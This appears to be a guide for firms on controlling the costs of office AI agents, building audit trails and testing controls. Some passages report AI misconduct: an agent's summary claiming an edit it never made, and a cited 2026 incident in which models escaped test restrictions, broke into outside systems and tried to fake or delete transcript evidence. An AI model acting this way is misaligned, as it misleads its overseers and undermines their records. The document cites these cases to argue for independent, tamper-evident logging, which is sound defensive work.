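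Alerts are still useful alongside a cap because they give someone time to find out why spending is high before work stops. Heil suggests setting them at 50% and 80% of the limit. The date matters as much as the percentage. A team that reaches 80% on the 26th is on course, but one that reaches it on the 9th has either underestimated its needs or has an agent that is wasting credits. Microsoft can also send an alert when any user reaches 70% of a personal limit (June 2026).

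Collab365's *Microsoft wipes Copilot spending alerts after Cost Management update* reported that an update in early August 2026 cleared existing alerts, and that administrators had to re-enter thresholds, monthly limits and recipients in each policy. Administrators who missed the news could have mistaken the lack of alerts for low spending.

Prepaid credits cap spending only if no other payment method takes over when they run out. According to a Microsoft notice, Copilot Chat use can't exceed the prepaid amount when pay-as-you-go is off. Under the newer spending policies, however, Microsoft's Pre-Purchase Plan is added to pay-as-you-go, so billing continues at the normal price after the prepaid credits run out.

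The plan's discounts run from 5% for 300,000 credits to 20% for 300 million, but they are also smaller than they may appear because unused credits expire after a year. A company that gets 6% off saves money only if it uses more than 94% of the credits it bought, and it is hard to forecast usage that closely when the product's costs vary so much. A firm in its first year is probably better off paying as it goes.

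### Budget controls in different products

The products differ in the smallest unit whose spending an administrator can limit. A per-person limit stops one employee from using up a team's credits, but it can't specifically limit a badly built agent that many people use.

| Product | What a limit can cover | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot spending policies (June 2026) | Everyone in a policy; each person | Whether the policy has any limit at all |
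| Microsoft Foundry (preview, Nov 2026) | A project, model, agent or session | Whether the threshold blocks use or only sends an alert |
| Claude Enterprise (Oct 2026) | A team, through a shared budget | Whether one person can use up the whole amount |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (April 2026) | A role | Whether an individual agent can now have its own cap |
| GitHub | The enterprise; a cost centre | Whether the hard stop is on for each limit |

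Anthropic introduced budgets for teams in April 2026. On 28 October, its *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced pooled budgets, which give each team one shared amount. They suit teams in which a few people do most of the agent work, but one person can use up the whole amount unless each person also has a limit.

In April 2026, OpenAI let administrators limit credits by role but not by individual agent. It added further spend controls in June, so administrators should check whether the current settings include a per-agent cap. Such a cap would be most useful for an agent that people in several roles share in a busy Slack channel.

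Microsoft's most precise controls are in Foundry, its platform for developers who build AI applications. According to Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (18 November 2026), an administrator sets a budget in dollars or tokens and decides whether the selected projects, agents or sessions share it or each get the full amount. The budget can reset daily, weekly or monthly. An administrator can also leave the threshold unset and watch spending before choosing a limit.

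These controls don't apply to Copilot Cowork, and Microsoft doesn't yet recommend them for production work. Still, they show what a buyer could reasonably ask for in an office suite. With a daily budget for each agent, a fault on Monday night would use up one day's credits, and the agent would be working again on Tuesday.

### How far spending can exceed a cap

A hard cap rarely stops spending at exactly the chosen amount because the budget system takes time to count the credits that agents have used. During this metering delay, agents can keep working until the system's count reaches the limit.

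Suppose agents reach the limit at noon and the metering delay is *d* minutes. The system learns of this only at *d* minutes past noon, and in the meantime the agents keep spending at their usual rate, *r* credits a minute. That adds *r* × *d* credits. The system then refuses new work, but tasks that are already running may be allowed to finish, which adds a further amount, *w*. The overshoot is therefore

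overshoot = *r* × *d* + *w*

If 50 runs each use 10 credits a minute, the agents spend 500 credits a minute. A delay of 30 minutes adds 15,000 credits, or $150. If the suite lets those runs finish and each takes another 20 minutes, *w* is 10,000 credits and the total overshoot is $250. These figures are illustrative. The rate should be the highest the company expects, because agents often reach a limit when they are unusually busy.

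The sum grows quickly if a person has to stop the runs. Heil reported in November 2026 that the overview in Microsoft's cost dashboard refreshes every four hours, so someone relying on it might not see the problem until four hours after it began. The cap may count credits faster than the dashboard shows them. The table uses the same 50 runs and leaves out *w*.

| How the spending stops | Delay | Overshoot |
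|---|---|---|
| A hard cap with the assumed metering delay | 30 minutes | $150 |
| A person watching a dashboard that refreshes every four hours | Up to 4 hours | Up to $1,200 |
| An email that takes a day, then a switch that takes two hours | Up to 26 hours | Up to $7,800 |

The last two rows assume that somebody reacts at once, which is unlikely on a Saturday.

Costs take hours to reach Microsoft's billing system, so Foundry reduces the delay by keeping its own running total. The total uses a snapshot of the customer's prices and tends to be slightly too high, so the cap usually takes effect a little early. A request that crosses the threshold can still finish. Changes to a budget can take 15 minutes to apply, so the 50 runs could cost another $75 after an administrator lowers the limit in an emergency.

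A company can allow for the overshoot by setting the cap below what it can afford. If it can afford 200,000 credits and expects an overshoot of 15,000, the cap should be 185,000. It can also limit the number of simultaneous runs, if the suite has such a setting, because halving the rate halves the first part of the formula. The company should ask the vendor how long the metering delay is, then measure it in a drill with a small cap.

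### When credits run out during a task

Suppose an agent is emailing 90 clients about a change of address and reaches its spending limit after the fortieth. If the employee restarts the task on the first of the month, the agent may start from the beginning and email those 40 clients again. The agent should save a list of completed items as it works. Preparing all 90 drafts before sending any is even safer, since most of the cost comes from the preparation.

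Whether a cap can interrupt a task in this way depends on when the product checks the budget. Foundry checks it at each request, and an agent makes many requests during one task, so Foundry can block the agent between any two steps. Agent flows, which are automated sequences of steps in Copilot Studio, can't start new runs when credits are short, according to PUPUWEB's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of a Microsoft notice. Blocking only new runs avoids half-finished work but lets spending go further over budget. Microsoft's June instructions for Cowork's spending policies don't cover what happens to a running task, so a company has to test this itself.

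Software can also treat a spent budget as a temporary fault. When a budget is exceeded, Foundry returns error 429, which programs commonly handle as a signal to slow down and retry. The response includes a header that identifies the exceeded budget as the cause, but a program that doesn't read it could keep retrying until the budget resets, perhaps weeks later.

Under a monthly limit, credits run out towards the end of the month, when some departments have payroll checks and sales reports due. As of June 2026, Microsoft's policies applied to people and services, so an administrator could not set credits aside for a particular task. The people responsible for month-end work need to be in a group with spare credit, and they should know how to do the work without the agent.

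Heil cites reports that one heavy user can cut off a whole team by using up the policy's pooled total, and Topedia Blog's description of the combined limit is consistent with this. Someone who has hardly used the agent all month may find it unavailable and not know why. The /cost command may not warn them, because a group limit can stop a person who still has personal credits left.

### Requests for more credit

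Employees can request access or more credits from within Copilot Cowork. In June 2026, an administrator could respond to a credit request by adjusting the employee's policy or adding them to another one. Policies applied to individuals only through security groups, so administrators had no quick way to give one person a few more credits.

An administrator in a hurry may therefore raise the limit for everyone. In the 100-person example, raising it from 4,000 credits to 11,000 for ten people's sake would increase the spending ceiling from $4,000 to $11,000. Moving those ten to a group with a higher limit takes a few minutes longer but raises the ceiling by only $700.

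The person who runs the suite usually can't judge whether another $70 of agent work is worth the money. The employee's manager probably can, especially if the request includes the number of tasks the employee ran and their results. Heil's rule is "no policy without an owner, a user limit and an alert", and the owner is the natural person to decide. The owner also needs a deputy, because an agent that stops on Friday afternoon may be halfway through work due on Monday. Any increase should have an end date, so that a limit raised for a busy month doesn't stay in place for the quieter months that follow.

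Managers who review these requests will see how much each employee uses the agent. Heil warns that in Germany, cost reports showing each person's daily credit use can give the works council, the employees' elected representatives, a right to take part in the decision. A company there should involve the council before turning on the reports.

### Loops, schedules and subagents

An agent can get stuck in a loop, repeating a step that can't succeed, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. Because the runtime resends the whole conversation at every step, a loop of 200 steps that each add 2,000 tokens would process about 40 million tokens, unless the runtime shortens the conversation.

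A monthly cap stops a loop only after the loop has used up the rest of the month's credits. A limit on steps, running time or failed attempts stops it much sooner. Where a suite offers none of these, the personal limit is the main protection, which is a good reason to set one.

Scheduled tasks can waste just as much even when the agent works correctly. MaestroLabs, which sells a rival note-taking product at a flat price, notes that a 200-credit task that runs 50 times a month costs $100 per user. If an employee sets that task to run every hour instead of once a day, it costs $1,440 in a 30-day month. A personal limit of 4,000 credits would stop the task after 20 runs, within the first day, but would also leave the employee without the agent for the rest of the month. Alerting the employee as well as the administrator would help, because the employee knows the intended schedule.

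Subagents, which are separate runs that the main agent starts to work on parts of a task in parallel, raise the spending rate. Five subagents may finish sooner than one agent, but they often cost more in total because each has to load its own material. The 50 runs in the overshoot example could belong to ten employees who each started a single task, so an administrator who counted tasks instead of runs would underestimate the spending rate by a factor of five.

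### Spending outside the policy

A spending policy covers only the services that the vendor has connected to it. In June 2026, Microsoft told administrators to manage other pay-as-you-go services on a separate billing page. A company could therefore have a firm cap on Cowork but a budget for its SharePoint agents that only sends email alerts. Credits bought from another vendor, or on an employee's expense account, appear in neither the policy nor the billing page.

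A spending policy can also start covering new services after the company has set its budget. *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let employees who reach the usage limit of their Copilot licence pay credits to keep their chosen model or continue free with Auto. General release is planned for mid-December 2026. Heil notes that existing policies will add this service automatically if the administrator has left that setting on. A budget sized for Cowork would then also pay for chat and might run out earlier. A pilot policy with no limits would let everyone it covers spend unlimited credits on chat.

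Shared apps are a smaller worry. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* confirmed in October 2026 that hosting and running an app built in Cowork or Copilot Studio uses credits, which supports the earlier user report of apps costing money when no AI runs. The guidance estimates 10 to 50 credits a month for a small team's app and 3,000 to 5,000 for one used across a large business unit. Twenty forgotten small apps would cost $2 to $10 a month, so an administrator should look for the large ones first.

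Topedia Blog's *Managing Copilot Spending Policies with Microsoft Graph and PowerShell (Preview)* (2026) found that administrators could not edit or delete a policy in the admin centre if a script had created it. Someone trying to lower a limit there in a hurry would get an error. The credit balances available to scripts were also unreliable in November, so companies shouldn't yet base their own spending cut-offs on them.

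According to Heil, no single switch removes the new chat service from every policy. The administrator has to remove it from each policy and turn off automatic admission, which requires a current list of policies and their owners.

### Cheap actions that do great harm

The price of an agent's work has little to do with the damage it can cause. Developers who connect their own agents to company data through Microsoft's Work IQ API pay 0.1 credits, or a tenth of a cent, for each call that performs an action or uses a tool. A limit of 4,000 credits would therefore allow 40,000 actions, any one of which could be a harmful mistake. A long analysis that only reads sales figures might cost $25 and put nothing at risk.

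Lowering the budget is a poor response to an agent that nobody fully trusts. The agent would stop earlier in the month, but until then it could still reach the same files and send the same emails. An administrator with such doubts should remove the connector's write access or require a person's approval.

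## Building an audit trail

To find out what went wrong with an agent's work, a firm needs a record that it was already keeping when the agent did the work. For example, a client might report that a review the agent emailed contains another company's sales figures. The account manager may remember approving the email but not what was in the attachment.

### What each record should contain

An investigator would want to know who asked for the review, which agent and version did the work, whose login it used, what it read, which tool it called with which parameters, who approved the email and what changed. The table lists these as fields, with invented details for the client review. The last column gives the best source for each.

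| Question | Fields | Sample entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Person, time and request; for a scheduled run, the schedule and who set it | A. Morgan, 2 December 2026, 15:31, "prepare Thursday's client review and send it" | Runtime |
| Which agent acted? | Agent and version, model, surface | Client-review agent, version 7; name and version of the model; desktop app | Runtime |
| Under whose identity? | Login used in each application, and whether people share it | Morgan's own email login; a shared read-only login for the customer database | Application |
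| On what data? | Each file, message or record the agent read, with its version | Account record 20418; 14 emails; "Q3 sales", version 5 | Runtime and application |
| With which tool and parameters? | The call the model proposed and the call the runtime executed | Send email to J. Ortiz, subject "Thursday's review", one attachment with fingerprint 9f2c; both calls identical | Runtime |
| Who approved it? | Rule, approver, time, decision, and what the screen showed | "Ask every time"; A. Morgan; allowed at 15:52:10; recipient, subject and file name | Runtime |
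| What changed? | Result, and the application's own entry number | Mail server accepted message 7731 at 15:52:14 | Application |
| Which entries belong together? | Run number and event number | Run 5520, event 31 | Runtime |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes, so the firm can check later which version of the report went out.

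With this record, the firm can quickly find that version 5 of "Q3 sales" belongs to another client and that the approval screen showed Morgan only the file's name. The firm can then change how the agent picks its sources and what the screen displays. Without the data field, the firm would have known only that an approved email went to the right person.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields for every event. It also keeps the proposed action separate from the executed one, so an investigator can catch a change made after approval. One field covers the versions of the agent's software and skills. When one agent gives work to another, a different field records who delegated it and with what authority.

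They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and vendors may forbid customers to log it. An office loses little by this, since the data field already shows that the agent chose the wrong spreadsheet, though the reasoning might help explain why.

Separate fields are also much easier to search than running text. In tests on artificial logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for safety-rule decisions and handovers between agents. Searches by field returned only relevant entries. Plain text searches returned about one relevant result in 77 for the safety-rule decisions and one in 13 for the handovers.

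A firm doesn't need to record every step in the same detail. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper without experiments, Brömme (2026) recommends setting the level of detail by risk and keeping the strongest evidence for external tool calls, approvals, data transfers and changes of privilege. That is sensible for an office too, but reading files can also be risky. In the example, the harmful step was opening the wrong file, so the firm should record at least the name and version of everything the agent reads.

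### Recording both the agent and the person

When an agent uses an employee's login, most applications record only the employee. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, keeps a fuller record. When an agent proposes a code change, the audit log records the action, marks the actor as an AI agent and identifies the person who started the work, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. A session number links the entry to the rest of the agent's work on that task.

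The feature became generally available on 26 February 2026. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* adds that a separate event shows when a session starts, finishes or fails. An investigator can therefore filter for agents' actions, narrow the results to one employee and open the session behind any action.

GitHub's audit log works only where GitHub runs both the agent and the application that the agent changes. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, agents in Visual Studio Code, a programming tool on the developer's own computer, are outside GitHub's management. The security firm Cantina notes that the log also omits prompts that users send to Copilot locally.

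When a scheduled Cowork task runs in Anthropic's cloud, the session belongs to an agent, and a separate field identifies the person who started the run, if Anthropic recorded one. But each run is a separate session, and no field contains the task's name or schedule (Anthropic, October 2026). A firm could begin each task's instructions with a fixed name, such as "Weekly client review, owner Morgan", so an investigator can find all of that task's runs by searching for the name.

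### What activity logs, telemetry and transcripts leave out

Vendors use the word "log" for several kinds of record, and a firm that has one may believe it has them all.

An activity log lists who did what and when. The sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the event type, time and chat ID, along with the user's email address, IP address and browser. This entry can show that Morgan started a chat at 15:31, but not what Morgan typed or what Claude did next.

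Cowork sends a telemetry event for each prompt, model response, tool result, request to the model, error and permission decision. If an employee has turned on automatic approval, the permission event also shows whether the screening model allowed the action, blocked it or produced no decision. Cowork refuses the action if there is no decision.

Telemetry includes costs and details of the employee's device, which Anthropic's transcripts lack. But Anthropic says current versions of the desktop app send no prompts, responses or tool inputs unless the company sets a policy on each device. In the client's case, default telemetry would show an investigator that a tool had read something successfully, but not which file.

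A transcript contains the employee's prompts, the agent's answers, its tool calls and the text of their results. It is the best source for working out how the wrong figures got into the review. Anthropic leaves out the model's reasoning and standing instructions, and replaces images and PDFs with placeholders. If the agent made the review as a PDF, the firm has to get the file from the mail system.

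Anthropic also shortens each tool input to 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,700 words of English, unless the person retrieving the transcript asks for more, so the transcript would contain only part of a long email. Anthropic's list of what a transcript contains doesn't include permission decisions, so an investigator who wants to know who approved the email also needs the telemetry.

Even the two together don't show whether the agent should have had access to the file. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a vendor's blog post, fairly criticizes the transcripts for this gap. The firm should keep a separate, dated history of permissions and agent settings, so an investigator can see what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

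### How the vendors' records compare

| | Claude Cowork (Oct 2026) | Workspace agents (April 2026) | Copilot Cowork (Dec 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Session transcripts; telemetry | Compliance logs; a trace of each run | Unified audit log |
| Text of the conversation | In the transcript | Messages the agent wrote are in the logs | In the user's mailbox, through a legal search tool |
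| Data and tools | Tool calls, with the text of their results | Connector calls, skills, and memory the agent read or changed | Files the agent read, created or modified, and whether it succeeded |
| Approvals | In the telemetry | Not on OpenAI's list of logged events | Not among the typical events Microsoft lists |

Two of the three vendors don't mention approvals in their lists of logged events. A firm that uses either product should approve one harmless action and refuse another, then check whether both decisions were recorded. OpenAI's run traces may well contain these records.

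By October, Anthropic's transcripts also covered Claude Tag and the company's add-ins for Google's office applications. The remaining gaps are mostly in Claude Code. The transcripts omit Claude Code's cloud sessions, sessions that run through a developer key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and local sessions under a zero-retention agreement.

Anthropic files conversations in the merged chat and Cowork product as chats, including any part that ran in the cloud, so an investigator who searches only the list of Cowork sessions will not find them.

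OpenAI's logs give more detail about how an agent came to act. They record when triggers are created, changed or deleted, so a firm can find out who set up a scheduled run. They also record when an agent reads, writes or deletes its memory, which helps explain an action based on something it stored weeks earlier. According to OpenAI, each connector call produces one event when the agent requests it and another when it completes. A request without a completion may mean that the call failed or that the second event hasn't arrived yet.

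Microsoft records Copilot Cowork in the same unified audit log as the rest of Microsoft 365, so an investigator can search the agent's and the employee's actions together. The general format for Copilot records has fields for the agent's name and version, the model, and every file or message that Copilot used. Another field marks documents in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection, meaning hidden text that tries to give the agent instructions. Microsoft also logs each browser task that Cowork starts.

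The audit records contain each message's number but not its text (Microsoft, December 2026). An administrator can therefore use them to check which files Cowork opened, without reading the conversation. The prompts and responses are in the employee's mailbox, where an authorised person can find them with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases.

Microsoft notes that Cowork's activity appears in Purview's activity explorer but not in the "Apps and agents" dashboard or on the AI observability page. Administrators' changes to agents have their own entries, but Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, found in February that these entries left out Microsoft's prebuilt agents.

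A firm with agents from several vendors can also use Purview to record some activity in other companies' AI applications. Microsoft charges by the number of these records and keeps them for 180 days.

### Late and repeated events

OpenAI's April 2026 terms are unusually precise about how its logs reach customers. Its compliance system writes events to files that nobody can alter afterwards, each covering about ten minutes. OpenAI aims to include 99% of events within 30 minutes. Every event is delivered at least once, so some may arrive twice.

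Suppose an agent starts work at 14:01 and sends its last email at 14:06. The log file for that period covers 14:00 to 14:10, so it appears four minutes after the run ends at the earliest, and some of the run's events may not appear until 14:36 or later. A security analyst watching these logs can discover a bad run and limit the consequences, but can't stop a five-minute run. Only a control that acts before the email goes out, such as an approval prompt or a blocked action, can do that.

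The delay also makes it risky to conclude that something did not happen. If the analyst searches at 14:20 and finds no email to a certain client, the event may not have arrived yet. If 15 people each run five tasks a day and each task produces 30 events, there are 2,250 events a day, and OpenAI's target allows about 22 of them to take more than half an hour to arrive. The firm should therefore run a daily report some hours after midnight, then run it again a day later to see whether the totals have changed.

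Repeated events cause the opposite mistake. If an agent emails 40 clients and three of the email events arrive twice, a simple count gives 43. Someone may then phone three clients to apologise for duplicates they never received. OpenAI gives each event its own number, which whoever builds the report should use to remove repeats.

Removing entries just because they have the same recipient, subject and text would hide real errors. If an agent sends a client the same email twice, it produces two events with different numbers, and the firm needs to see both.

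A company has to collect Anthropic's transcripts itself, and it can miss some if it times its requests badly. For example, a program might run every hour and request the sessions active since its previous run. If Anthropic is still processing a session's last step when the program runs, that session may fall between two requests and never be collected. Anthropic advises having each request cover a period that starts a few minutes before the previous run, then removing the duplicates this creates. In Cowork's telemetry, event numbering restarts when a session resumes after a break, so an investigator should sort events by time first.

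Half an hour matters much less after an incident. Brömme points out that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

An agent usually ends a task by writing a short summary of what it did. The model generates this summary the same way as the rest of its output, as text that fits the conversation, so it can be wrong even when the runtime has worked perfectly. Busy people are still likely to treat it as the record because it is well written and quick to read.

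A summary may also leave out something that went wrong, such as a file the agent couldn't find. A firm can tell its agents to list everything they couldn't do, but it should not rely on them to do so.

An invented transcript in Anthropic's documentation shows an agent reporting work that the transcript doesn't record. A user asks the agent to fix a failing software test. The agent reads the test file and then reports that it has updated the file, but no step in the transcript edits anything. Anthropic probably just shortened the sample, but a reviewer who finds the same gap in a real transcript should assume the file is unchanged until someone has checked it.

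The runtime is a better source because it carries out the tool calls, but its record can also be incomplete. For Cowork sessions on an employee's computer, Anthropic reconstructs the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, so it shows what the employee asked for and what Claude returned, but not what happened on the device. If the agent runs a script that deletes 300 files, the transcript contains the script and any text the script returned. The firm has to check the computer or its backups to learn which files are gone.

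A firm therefore needs the connected application's records as well as the runtime log. The mail system can confirm that a message was sent and show whether it bounced. The customer database can list every edit, including any the agent made through a browser instead of the connector. When the two sources disagree, the application's records are usually better evidence of what changed, and the runtime log is usually better evidence of why.

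Agents may also interfere with records they can reach. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during internal security tests and broke into outside systems. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts. These models were working on hacking tasks, so an agent that drafts client reviews is far less likely to do this. Still, it takes little effort to store the logs where the agent's login has no access.

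The summary is still useful because a reviewer can check it against system records. If it mentions 12 emails and the mail system contains 11, the reviewer can start with that discrepancy.

### Making tampering visible

People have more reason than agents to alter a log, for example an administrator whose own mistake is in it. Several recent proposals make such changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions on a separate server, the hash of entry *i* is

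*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *c*ᵢ)

where H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the content of the entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous one. If someone edits entry 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored with entry 13. A program that recalculates the chain from the start finds the first break. It can also tell an altered entry from a missing one, because a deletion leaves a hole in the numbering.

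Somebody who controls the whole database could recalculate every hash from entry 12 onwards and leave no break in the chain. The firm can detect this if it regularly copies the latest hash to a place that person can't change, because the rewritten chain would no longer match the copied hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put the copy on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They group the events into batches of 100 and publish only one hash per batch. To show that an email was in the batch, the firm needs that event's record and about seven other hashes, and can keep the other 99 events private. In their tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

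At that rate, the 15 people in the earlier example would generate about 25 megabytes of extra data a month, so neither cost nor speed is a reason to skip this protection. Few offices need the blockchain, however. It has an advantage when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. The researchers consider linked hashes and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Write-once storage accepts new files but lets nobody change them. A small firm could copy its logs there every night and give the account to someone other than the suite's administrator.

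OpenAI's unalterable files already do part of this job, but the protection covers only OpenAI's own copy. If a firm downloads the files to an ordinary folder, anyone with access to that folder can edit the firm's copy.

None of these methods makes a record true or complete. Linked hashes reveal changes to an entry after the system has stored it, but they can't detect an event that never reached the recorder or an entry that was already false when it was hashed. Brömme notes that a compromised logging system could replace a damaging event with a harmless one before computing the hash.

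### How long to keep the records

The vendors' retention periods differ so much that a firm that uses two suites may have six years of evidence from one and a month from the other.

| Record | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activity log | Six years, whatever period the customer sets for chats |
| Cowork transcripts, employee's computer | Six years, or the customer's own period; at most 30 days with the US health-privacy settings |
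| Cowork transcripts, cloud | No set period |
| OpenAI compliance logs | 30 days |
| GitHub audit log for agents | Searchable for 180 days |

A firm that wants to keep logs from OpenAI's product for more than 30 days has to download them continuously (OpenAI). Elastic sells a connector that does this and resumes after the last file it collected. If such a program stops just as the person in charge of it leaves for three weeks, that person will have only nine days after returning to notice and repair it before records start to be permanently lost. The program should alert a second person when no new file has arrived for a day.

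Transcripts with "no set period" for retention can still be lost when someone deletes a chat or changes a Slack channel. Deleting a chat also deletes any cloud session that Claude started from it. Claude Tag transcripts are deleted when the firm removes the agent from a Slack channel or deletes the channel. An administrator tidying up old channels could unknowingly destroy evidence, so the firm should export the transcripts first.

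Customers can shorten Anthropic's retention periods, but the same period applies to the whole organisation and also covers employees' chats. Anthropic points out that if a regulated department needs a short period, everybody gets it. A firm that deletes transcripts after 90 days therefore also deletes older chats that employees wanted to return to. Lengthening the period later doesn't restore deleted data.

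### The cost to employees' privacy

A complete transcript contains everything an employee typed, including personal questions such as how to word a message about an illness or whether a manager's behaviour is normal. Anthropic warns that its transcripts don't mask passwords or personal data. Cowork's telemetry contains less, but always includes the employee's email address and the paths of connected folders. Those paths can reveal sensitive information too, for example if a folder is called "Grievance against Parker".

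Employees who believe their employer reads the logs may ask the agent fewer questions, or ask them in a private account where the firm has no record. Logging everything could therefore give the firm a less complete record of what people do. It is hard to know how often this happens, but the risk is a reason to collect no more text than the firm needs.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that a firm can keep a record and still restrict who reads it. It can let the person who looks for unusual activity see actions but not conversations, and it can log every time somebody opens a transcript. Microsoft's tools for detecting insider risks and improper communication replace users' names with pseudonyms and restrict access by role. OpenAI logs each authenticated request to its compliance system.

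Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and encrypt every event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, which decrypt only those events. The protection depends on the firm's cooperation, because one higher-level key decrypts a whole batch, and a court could demand it.

Divided access has weaknesses in ordinary products too. Pseudonyms do little to hide identities in a team of 15, where everyone knows who handles a certain client. An Anthropic access key that can retrieve one employee's sessions can retrieve everyone's in the organisations it covers. The firm therefore has to keep that key inside a program that enforces its own access rules, rather than give it to individual reviewers.

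For the 100-person firm with one part-time administrator, the following division seems workable. The periods are judgements.

| Record | Keep for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields for write actions and approvals | Two years | The administrator and one reviewer |
| Telemetry without message text | Six months | The administrator |
| Full transcripts | Six months | Two people together, with a written reason |
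| List of transcripts opened, by whom and why | Two years | A person chosen by the employees |

A system can delete text and keep the action fields without breaking a chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* computes its hashes from the decision and a fingerprint of the contents, not the contents, so the system can erase an old message and still show that the agent sent it, who approved it and that nobody has altered the entry. It also records the erasure.

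Employees should know all this before they get the agent, including whether managers may use the records to judge performance. The safest rule is to prohibit that use. In Germany, the works council's right to take part in decisions about per-person cost reports probably applies even more strongly to transcripts.

### When the EU AI Act requires logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. OpenAI's 30-day retention period would be much too short, so a customer with a high-risk use has to store its own copy of the logs.

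These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers the part of the Act with the logging duties. Before a firm sets its retention periods, its lawyers should check the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments.

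Most office agents, such as those that prepare client reviews, schedule meetings or summarise contracts, are outside these rules. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not on how powerful it is or how much data it can access. Annex III covers AI in areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. In employment, it includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate people's performance.

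A general-purpose agent can become a high-risk system under the EU AI Act in an afternoon. For example, someone in the personnel department asks it to rank 200 applicants, finds the result useful and turns the request into a shared skill. The Act has exceptions for narrow preparatory tasks, but they don't apply when the system profiles people, and ranking applicants will often involve that. If the vendor didn't intend the product for such work, the firm may also take on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose.

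If a firm has an agent read employees' transcripts from the audit trail and score their productivity, it is using AI to monitor and evaluate workers. From December 2027, the firm would have to keep logs of that agent too, and inform the affected employees and their representatives before using it.

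## Testing the controls and stopping an agent

A settings page shows what an administrator chose, but the product may behave differently. An audit log can also omit events that the vendor's documentation lists. A firm can find such faults only by testing, preferably before it has to stop an agent in a hurry.

### Controls that failed in Microsoft 365

The best-documented failures are in Microsoft 365, which outside specialists test heavily. The shortage of reports about other suites is therefore only weak evidence that their controls work better.

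Many companies label sensitive emails "Confidential" and use a rule meant to keep Copilot from processing them. By January 2026 the rule was failing for the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise confidential messages stored there. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the fault on 21 January. In its advisory of 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue", and by 10 February a fix was reaching customers. It was unclear whether a recent update had caused the fault or it had always been there.

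The technology news site DIGIT reported that Microsoft told the BBC nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because Copilot works within each employee's permissions, but the companies had set the rule to keep those messages away from the AI altogether. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service staff in England, according to BBC reporting carried by Ada Derana.

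An earlier fault affected the audit log. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a record of opening it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the researcher found this by chance, so ordinary employees could have come across it too. Someone at another security company had told Microsoft about the problem a year earlier.

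Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and rated the fault "important", but told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log listed the files correctly in an independent test a few days later. Neither account gives the underlying cause. A company investigating a leak from before the fix could be relying on an incomplete log without knowing it.

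The third case shows why a firm should repeat its tests. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft's log omitted four kinds of agent changes listed in the documentation. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog, which sells monitoring software, confirmed the fix. By 13 November two of the four were missing again. In January one of those two appeared intermittently, and in March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog doesn't say what caused the original gap or its return.

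### Five tests in order

A firm should run these tests with invented data and at least two ordinary test accounts before it gives the agent to more people. The record test comes before the stop test because the tester needs working records to tell whether an agent stopped.

| Test | Pass mark | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An ordinary account tries what the settings forbid | Every forbidden attempt fails on every surface, and a similar permitted action succeeds | After each vendor update |
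| 2. A test group spends to a small cap | Spending stops within the overshoot the firm allowed for, and the alert reaches the right person | Every quarter, and after any change to billing |
| 3. Testers perform known harmless actions on every surface, then look for them in the records | Every action appears, with the correct person, agent and file | A few actions every month |
| 4. An administrator stops a running task | The agent changes nothing after five minutes, and its next scheduled run doesn't start | Every quarter, sometimes with the deputy in charge |
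| 5. The administrator compares the settings with a saved copy | Somebody can explain and accept every difference | After each vendor update |

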